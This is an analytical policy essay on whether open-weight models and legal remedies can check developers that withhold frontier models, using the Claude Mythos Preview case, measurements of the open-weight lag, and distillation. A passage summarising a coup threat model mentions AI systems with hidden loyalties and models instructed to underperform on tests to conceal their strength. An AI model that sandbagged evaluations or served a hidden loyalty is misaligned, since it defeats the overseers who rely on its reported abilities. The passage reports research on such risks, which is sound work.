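# Can open-weight models, antitrust law and compelled access check an AI developer that withholds its best models?

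## What it means to withhold a model, and what would count as a check

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and sell access to most of them. They finish some models but keep them for their own staff, a short list of partners or a government. A company that does this has an ability that its rivals, its customers and perhaps its regulators lack. Proposals for limiting the resulting power include freely downloadable models from other developers, antitrust law, legal orders to share, publicly funded computing and duties to disclose. Most of these remedies developed around products on the market, which a withheld model may never reach.

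### Weights, interfaces and three ways to withhold

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs huge quantities of text through thousands of chips and adjusts the weights until the output improves. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model and change its behaviour with further training. Developers of open-weight models publish the file. Most frontier developers keep it on their own servers, and customers use the model through a chat application or through an interface that lets their own software send text and receive text back. The company can log a customer's requests, refuse them or close the account.

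Anyone who can query a model through an interface can test it, build products on it and collect its answers. A competitor can then train another model on those answers, which is called distillation. Outsiders can do none of this with a withheld model, meaning a finished model that the developer does not offer to the general public.

Withholding takes three forms. In internal deployment, the company uses the model itself, for example to write code or do research, and outsiders may not know the model exists. In a restricted release, the company gives access only to chosen partners or a government, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking capabilities. In exclusive state use, a government is the only user or has a version nobody else can get. This last form needs separate treatment because the state also runs the courts and agencies that would enforce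 most remedies.

The distinction between withheld and released models is less clear than these definitions suggest. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have few safety restrictions, while the public later gets a more restricted version under the same name.

Companies have several motives for withholding a model, and the motive affects how long they withhold it. Safety is the most familiar. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 amid fears about what others would do with it, and Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treats this as a precedent for the alarm over Mythos. A company may also withhold a model because each answer takes more computing than the public would pay for, or because customers can't copy a model it doesn't sell. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more guardrails, it sent queries that looked like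 distillation to an older model without telling the user. Researchers objected and the company apologised, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Governments can also request or impose restrictions. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the same weeks of 2026, describes both the US government and Anthropic limiting what others could do with frontier models.

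Commercial advantage is the motive most likely to last. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), give the example of Google, whose engineers use an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Selling a model brings in revenue, but if the model is good at AI research, competitors can use it to catch up. The case for keeping a model in-house therefore gets stronger as the model gets better. A company that withholds a model for safety can release it once defenders have repaired the flaws it finds, but the commercial motive has no similar end point.

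### How far internal models run ahead

Ashwin Acharya, an independent researcher, and Oscar Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take their main example from August 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, it had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics competition for school students, and it did not plan to release that model for months. Acharya and Delaney say this is usual practice, and that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months inside the company before launch, partly for safety testing, which they welcome. They expect the gap to widen, and think some important systems may never be released.

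Holding time is the period between when a developer first has a capability and when it releases that capability to the public. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives figures for two earlier models. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its pretraining ended, and OpenAI kept its o1 model secret for ten months. The GPT-4 figure somewhat overstates OpenAI's head start, since the model still needed further training and tests after pretraining. However, Redwood finds that companies now release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, and attributes this to competition between them.

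That may be right about products, but it fits less well with what OpenAI did on 6 October 2026, when it published a batch of new mathematical results. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed them to an "internal frontier model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that there were 722 papers and that the model was unreleased. Both could be true if the pressure to sell acts mostly on models built to be sold, since a research model that already produces publishable mathematics is useful to its owner without any customers.

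All these cases come from a biased sample. Outsiders know about the olympiad model and the mathematics model because OpenAI chose to announce their results. Outsiders cannot measure how long a developer has held a model it says nothing about, so the known cases do not show how large the gap normally is.

The holding time also affects how to read claims that open-weight models are "months behind". Suppose a developer holds a capability for *h* months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it *r* months after the sale begins. The public then gets a version it can run for itself *h + r* months after the developer first had the capability. With o1's ten-month hold and an assumed release lag of four months, the total is fourteen months. Outsiders comparing released models observe only *r*. The total is shorter if a follower reaches the capability independently, and *r* is negative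 if the follower does so before the leader sells it. If the leader never sells it, *r* is undefined, and when the public gets the capability depends on what followers can do without a model to copy or test against.

### Why slow diffusion might limit power

The position under test comes from writers who expect AI's effects to spread slowly. Its founding text is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which allows for very large effects. They distinguish four stages: inventing a new AI method, building products with it, deciding to adopt those products, and diffusion, the spread of the technology into wide use. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power took nearly forty years from Edison's first central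 generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, and they think this holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

From this they conclude that a capable model has little power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, until somebody lets it make consequential decisions. Organisations tend to grant that authority step by step as a system proves reliable, so regulators and competitors have time to respond. The main danger in their account is that people and organisations will use AI for their own ends, and they name concentration of power among the resulting harms. They therefore reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping strong AI in few hands, which they think would reduce competition and leave society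 exposed to single points of failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. They recommend transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of adverse events and more technical expertise in government. They also favour competition, including open model releases, and several regulators rather than one. They warn that measures that spread capability help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so governments should pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), adds a shared research institution with frontier-scale computing and access to state-of-the-art models. He accepts that it would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories.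 It would also need companies willing to contribute, and a company may be unwilling to share the model it most wants to keep.

Narayanan and Kapoor see benefits and risks "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". A model that is never sold can still be deployed internally, as when an AI company uses its own model to work on its own code. The company has engineers who know the system and no outside customer to persuade, so most of the obstacles that slowed electrification are weak there. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this case when they list, among the practices they think reduce resilience, "AI organizations" that a developer controls and runs in parallel with traditional ones. They explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study.

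In a later paper, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which happens slowly. But they argue that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by "at most a few months, not years", because of open-weight models and wide access through interfaces. Restricting access therefore gives defenders only a little time. The same reasoning implies that a company's private lead is short, but it relies on companies continuing to sell access to strong models, which a company stops doing when it withholds them.

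In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) openly assume that AI will keep improving quickly and that highly capable models will "continue to be widely available", with human and organisational change setting the pace of the effects. They also give a reason to think that a private lead in AI research would grow slowly. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing divide between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. This is real evidence against a runaway lead, but it is limited because outside researchers can run such tests only on models that developers let them use.

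### Why exclusive access might be enough

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the opposing worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and their ability to refuse limits what a ruler can do. AI that surpasses top human experts could remove that limit in three ways: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, or a few people's exclusive access to abilities such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Slow diffusion is a fair reply to the first two, which work only after armies and governments have put AI to wide use, but exclusive access could work before then.

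On exclusive access, Davidson and colleagues argue that different groups could keep one another in check if everyone had these abilities. But they think developers will probably withhold the most dangerous ones, for good safety reasons, and share milder ones after a delay. In their view, a delay of months is tolerable today, but once AI speeds up AI research, the same delay could cover an enormous difference in capability. Rising costs also reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and automation reduces the number of people inside each company who need access to the best model. A chief executive could cite productivity to demand unrestricted use, and a head of state could cite national security. They add that the few people left with access could conceal how strong their systems are, even by instructing a model to underperform on tests, and that automated weapons research would need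 no human staff who might blow the whistle.

Plotters would need AI far beyond the systems of April 2025, when the three wrote, though they thought it plausible within five or ten years. The plotters would also have to turn access into force or office. Hacking a state's autonomous weapons is possible only if the state has deployed some. Building a private arsenal requires factories and materials, which take time to acquire and are hard to hide. Advice on propaganda or a constitution's weak points requires very little beyond a leader willing to use it, so the argument from slow diffusion is weakest there. Even without a coup, a company with sole use of a strong hacking or research model has an advantage over rivals and regulators in ordinary disputes.

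The two camps' recommendations overlap more than their forecasts do. Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose capabilities and how they use their computing power, and to share access with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour transparency and dispersed control. The two camps disagree about how much time there is, and about whether ordinary competition will spread the strongest capabilities or developers will have to be compelled to share them.

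### Four questions for any remedy

A check here is anything that lets people outside the company limit what it can do with its lead, or catch up with it. Whether a proposed remedy counts as a check depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does it reveal that the capability exists?
2. Does it give outsiders the capability or its equal?
3. Does it act before the lead has been used?
4. Does it bind when the state is the user?

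A developer can reveal a capability without sharing it. OpenAI published mathematics papers that showed what its internal model could do and gave the results, but nobody outside the company got the model. Disclosure still has some effect, because competitors who know a capability is possible can try to match it and legislators can ask about it. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of internally deployed models; California and other states have since passed disclosure laws that vary in scope. An equal capability can come from an open-weight model, a rival's product or a licensed copy, and it need not share any code with the original.

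How soon a rival must match a withheld model to act as a check depends on how the model is used. If the owner uses it for hacking, the rival must match it before the owner finds and exploits a flaw. If the owner uses it for research, the rival must do so before the model helps to train its successor. A later match may still help consumers, but it can't prevent either use. Acharya and Delaney cite the evaluation organisation METR, which in 2025 found that the length of software task an AI system could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, withholding a model for ten months gives its owner a lead of about 2.7 times in task length, and faster progress would make that lead larger. If a remedy takes years to work, the developer will have built several newer generations of models by then.

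Checks that depend on enforcement are hardest to apply when the state itself is using the withheld model. An agency can fine a company for breaking a disclosure rule, but it is poorly placed to act when its own government asked for the secrecy, and the rule may not cover a classified programme at all. Open-weight models don't depend on enforcement once they are public, but they help only if somebody has built one as good as the model the state is using.

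## How long open-weight models take to catch up: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. It gave access to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic also let government evaluators test the model. This makes the case unusually useful, because outsiders know roughly what a competing model had to match and can date when one did.

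### What the partners had

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

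Real networks are harder to attack than these ranges, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

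The research organisation Epoch AI explains the difference in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Evaluators had worked with two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one that the Glasswing participants received in April. The often-quoted figure of 3 in 10 therefore probably understates the capabilities of the version the participants received.

Epoch also estimated the lead in months. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

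Most of those benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded across 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but companies were also spending far more on looking for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. People without access to the model were therefore much closer to the partners in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

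### Whether an open-weight model has matched it

The serious attempts to match Mythos Preview came from Chinese companies. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran it on the same tests as Mythos Preview. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes ExploitBench, in which a model must build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. On a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 80%. The two models scored almost the same on school mathematics competitions and graduate-level science questions, but both were close to full marks, so those tests could hardly have shown a difference between them.

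Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came closer in July. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. On average it completed 17 steps, fewer than Mythos Preview did in its first result and far fewer than the 28.5 that the best American models managed by then. If a single success counts as a match, the lag was under four months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the planned publication of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. On the 41 ExploitBench flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of attack, in which the intruder can run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved it on about 20.

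Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai presented its next model, GLM-5.3, as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represented. The company compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor that Anthropic released in June. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5: 84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark, but 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench, and 130 attack-development tasks against 247 in a six-hour test. The near-tie on CyberGym means little, because Epoch suspects that the best models have nearly saturated that benchmark.

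A model that does worse in these comparisons can still do damage. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them, and GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The following month, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5. AISI based this finding on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

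By December 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos Preview at autonomous attacks on simulated networks, by AISI's measurement, about seven months after Mythos Preview's restricted release. This is an inference, since AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which is stronger than Mythos Preview. There is no equally good evidence of a match in exploit development, where Epoch found the large jump. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability, so the company could perhaps have made it more capable.

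Seven months is faster than Epoch's estimate suggested. A model seven months ahead of trend is at a level that closed models would otherwise have reached in November 2026. If open-weight models then took four to seven months more, AISI's estimate of the lag in July, they would have reached that level between March and June 2027. Followers may have sped up, or Mythos Preview's real lead may have been near the bottom of Epoch's interval, since a three-month lead plus a four-month lag gives seven months. Because the ranges and Epoch's index test somewhat different skills, a model could also match Mythos on one before the other.

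Seven months may be too slow to act as a check. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (hired hackers probing a company's defences) in under three weeks. About ten such periods fit between April and November. The Glasswing partners used that time to repair software, but an owner with other aims could have used it to break in. Anthropic had also advanced by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not the company's most capable model.

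### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the release lag by taking an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that performed as well, and counting the time between the two. Their studies differ in what they test, what they accept as a match and which day they count from.

Epoch AI measures general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was no better than that day's best open-weight model, allowing for statistical noise. It then averaged the time gaps across all the days. In October 2025, Epoch AI had plotted the best open and closed scores since January 2023 as two lines over time and averaged the horizontal distance between them. The gap varied widely around that average. In 2024, Meta's open-weight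 Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka used a simpler rule and a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public.

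The two government institutes tested individual models directly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each, and then ran them on its ranges. CAISI tests mathematics, science and software as well as hacking, and combines the results with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would move to odds of ten to one, or about 91%. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the aggregate result that CAISI produced for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring.

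Lyptus Research instead used 291 hacking tasks to measure how long a human would need for the ones a model can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes the results.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available since January 2023 | General | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
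| CAISI, via Digital Watch, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Lyptus, via The Decoder, 2026 | Open models as a group | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
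| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

### Why the figures disagree

Testing different models explains only some of the spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's general measure. On AISI's short hacking tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was only five months older, but on the range "The Last Ones" it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led in hacking. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model may stall on a range because it lacks the hacking skill for one step or because it loses its way in a long task, and the score alone doesn't show which.

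Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is close to the shortest that its data allow, because its test for catching up is lenient. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. A rough calculation from Epoch's other figures also gives a longer lag, of nearly seven months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 index points, with an interval of 7 to 11, and the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

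Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ only because 29 days passed between them. The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one arrives. A release-day figure therefore captures the lag at its shortest, while Epoch's daily average also counts the days between releases. The lag also depends on the model. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind on release, DeepSeek-R1 at 130, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, at 175. In December, anyone who couldn't or wouldn't use a Chinese model was therefore nearly six months behind instead of three.

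Hardware adds a further delay for individuals. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A university or a rival company can use the big open-weight models soon after release, but an individual may wait several months longer for a comparable model that runs at home.

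Public benchmarks make followers look better than private ones do. Developers can train on published questions, by accident or on purpose, and they can keep adjusting a model until it scores better on a well-known test. One comparison of 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch accepts that its estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason.

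Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Private tests can also understate a model's ability. Testers often avoid sending private questions to a Chinese developer's servers and rent the model from another host, and a badly configured host can make it perform worse than it should. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the model's weaker result on CAISI's test.

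The comparison also depends on how much is spent running each model. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, could handle hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and 10.5 hours with ten million. Open-weight models are often cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A follower could spend the difference on more attempts to make up some of the lag. Extra attempts don't always help, though. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled.

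For a case like Mythos Preview, the worst weakness of a backward-looking study is that it cannot measure a lead until somebody has closed it. AISI's July figure of 4–7 months came from matching GLM-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, both from before Mythos Preview. By then the partners had been using Mythos Preview for three months and GLM-5.2 was far behind it, but none of this affected the figure. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the recent jumps. The measured gap shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, which is real progress against older models, but in July it was no evidence of how long the public would wait for the newest capability. Only the December test could show that, and AISI concluded then that the gap had "broadly held".

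The higher figures deserve more weight in judging power, because a company that keeps a model to itself uses it on its own code, its own research or somebody else's network, and those problems resemble private tests more than public ones. These figures suggest a release lag of roughly five to eight months on hard work, with the two or three months from Raschka's general index as a best case. AISI measures the gap to find out how much time defenders have before dangerous abilities become available without safeguards. It would welcome the longer lag, which protects the people attackers might target as well as the developer's lead.

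### Adding the time before release

All these studies date a closed model from its release or announcement, so they leave out any time the developer held it privately before then. Epoch notes that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The wait that matters for a developer's power is the release lag plus this holding time.

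Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the sale begins, which is Epoch's generous figure. The open-weight model is then seven months behind what the developer's own staff had. How large a gap in ability that represents depends on the rate of progress. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Most of the tasks involve software. In 2025, METR estimated that this length doubled every seven months, and in November 2026 it reported that the doubling now took about 3.6 months.

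If task length doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months means a 2^(*L*/*d*)-fold difference in task length. The release lag alone gives a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. Including the holding time raises it to 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.8. So if the best open-weight model can do a task that takes a skilled person eight hours, the best model on sale can do one that takes about 17 hours, and the developer's internal model one that takes about 31. An outsider who compares only released models misses the gap between 17 and 31 hours.

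The result depends heavily on both inputs. At the doubling time of 2025, the same seven months would have meant a factor of only 2, so a delay of the same length now means a much larger difference in ability. If the hold were as long as o1's, the factor would be about 15. If the hold stayed at three months but the release lag were the eight months that private benchmarks suggest, the factor would be about 8.

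The sum depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- The lag on Epoch's general index carries over to METR's software tasks. Different skills have different lags, so this is a convenience. Epoch found about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. In hacking, Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months, which happens to equal its estimate of the lag, so open models there could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones could.
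- The product has the full ability of the internal model. Companies sometimes add restrictions before they sell a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. For the restricted abilities, the holding time continues after the product goes on sale.
- Internal models improve at the same rate as the public models that METR tests. This is true if the holding time stays constant, since the public then sees the same curve a few months late. It fails if companies hold each new model for longer than the last.

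To see how much the last assumption matters, suppose the holding time grows by one month every four months. In each four-month period, the public then sees only three months of internal progress, so a public doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to an internal one of 2.7 months. Outsiders could see progress slow down while the developer's own models improved as quickly as before.

The sum of the holding time and the lag can't be calculated for a model that the developer never releases, because the holding time doesn't end and there is no release from which to count the lag. This was partly true of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general sale. Even so, GPT-5.5 came very close to the model's early version within weeks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of the model's successor on AISI's ranges by November. Seven months is still a minimum, because the count starts when the partners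 got access, and Anthropic's staff had the early version before that.

Researchers could count those months only because Anthropic had announced the model and let AISI and CAISI test it. If Anthropic had done neither, Kimi K3.1 Pro might have come out on the same day or later, but nobody outside Anthropic could have said whether it had caught up. Followers can learn from the models that leading companies sell, so lags measured when releases were frequent may underestimate how long catching up takes when those companies keep more models to themselves.

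## What followers depend on: distillation, chips and the decision to publish

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Anthropic's Mythos models even though Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Moonshot is a follower, a developer that reaches a capability after the leader does. Followers draw on stronger models' answers, published research, chips, and the knowledge that someone else has succeeded. Withholding a model cuts off its answers but has less effect on the other inputs. The public gains a model it can run itself only if the follower then decides to publish its weights.

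### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a list of prompts. The follower sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, stores the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to reduce

L(*θ*) = −Σₜ log p_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. L falls as the student assigns higher probability to the teacher's answers. The formula doesn't include the teacher's weights, so a follower needs only the teacher's answers. An ordinary customer account is enough to get them, but the method doesn't work without an account.

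Followers can also use a teacher model without copying its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes laboratories using its model Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished response.

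A developer that publishes only a withheld model's results gives followers very little to distil from. They can train on the mathematics papers from OpenAI's internal model, but they cannot query the model itself. Products derived from a withheld model are more useful to them. Frontier developers routinely distil their large models into cheaper ones for customers, and a follower that queries the cheaper model learns indirectly from the withheld one.

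### How much of the followers' progress it explains

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the laboratories gained access through resellers with networks of fraudulent accounts. It said about 24,000 accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower can therefore begin learning from a new model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

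How much this helped is disputed. Anthropic wrote that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in a joint report, attributing "much of the PRC's apparent progress" to extraction. Anthropic and the committees each favor policies that these claims support. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and fast Chinese progress looks like evidence that the limits have failed unless copying explains it. The committees want to penalize extraction. Anthropic is well placed to count the exchanges, but the count measures how much a laboratory took, not how much its model gained from it.

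Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. About 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. If Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were as long as MiniMax's, Moonshot collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over 1 billion. Distillation from Claude could then have contributed a good deal to MiniMax's models and much less to DeepSeek's.

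The student's size also matters. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. From this and similar evidence, which it calls patchy, Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several times over. It doubts that this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage, and the real disadvantage is larger, because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch also cites the machine-learning writer Nathan Lambert, who points out that reasoning skills usually require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to set up and pay for itself.

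The amount each lab took from Claude doesn't match its results very well either. MiniMax took the most by far, yet the open-weight models that came closest to Mythos were from Moonshot and Z.ai, and Anthropic's complaint did not name Z.ai. This mismatch is only suggestive, since Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on Claude, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying explains most of the progress.

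### Catching up with a model nobody can query

The House committees report that in September 2026 an American frontier developer found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. They don't name the developer or give its results, but Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's test set-up may produce slightly higher scores than CAISI's, since the older GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in Z.ai's test and 21% in CAISI's. If the comparison holds, a follower took about five months to match Mythos Preview in the skill where its lead had looked largest.

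Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, according to the model card. In post-training, a developer refines a model that has already learned from bulk text, and this is also when it would use distilled answers. Followers couldn't query Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 was on sale from April and Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos, from June. The case therefore suggests that one company gains limited protection by withholding a model while it and its rivals sell others nearly as good. It doesn't show that followers can manage without another developer's model to distil. Epoch expects that followers would find it hard to keep up through distillation if the leading laboratories kept their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers.

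Knowing that a method exists helps followers even without access to the model, because they will spend more on looking for it. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Mythos Preview had a similar effect even though it was withheld. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the model's hacking capabilities worried the Chinese government and prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions. To deny followers this help, a developer has to keep the model's existence secret, as OpenAI at first did with o1.

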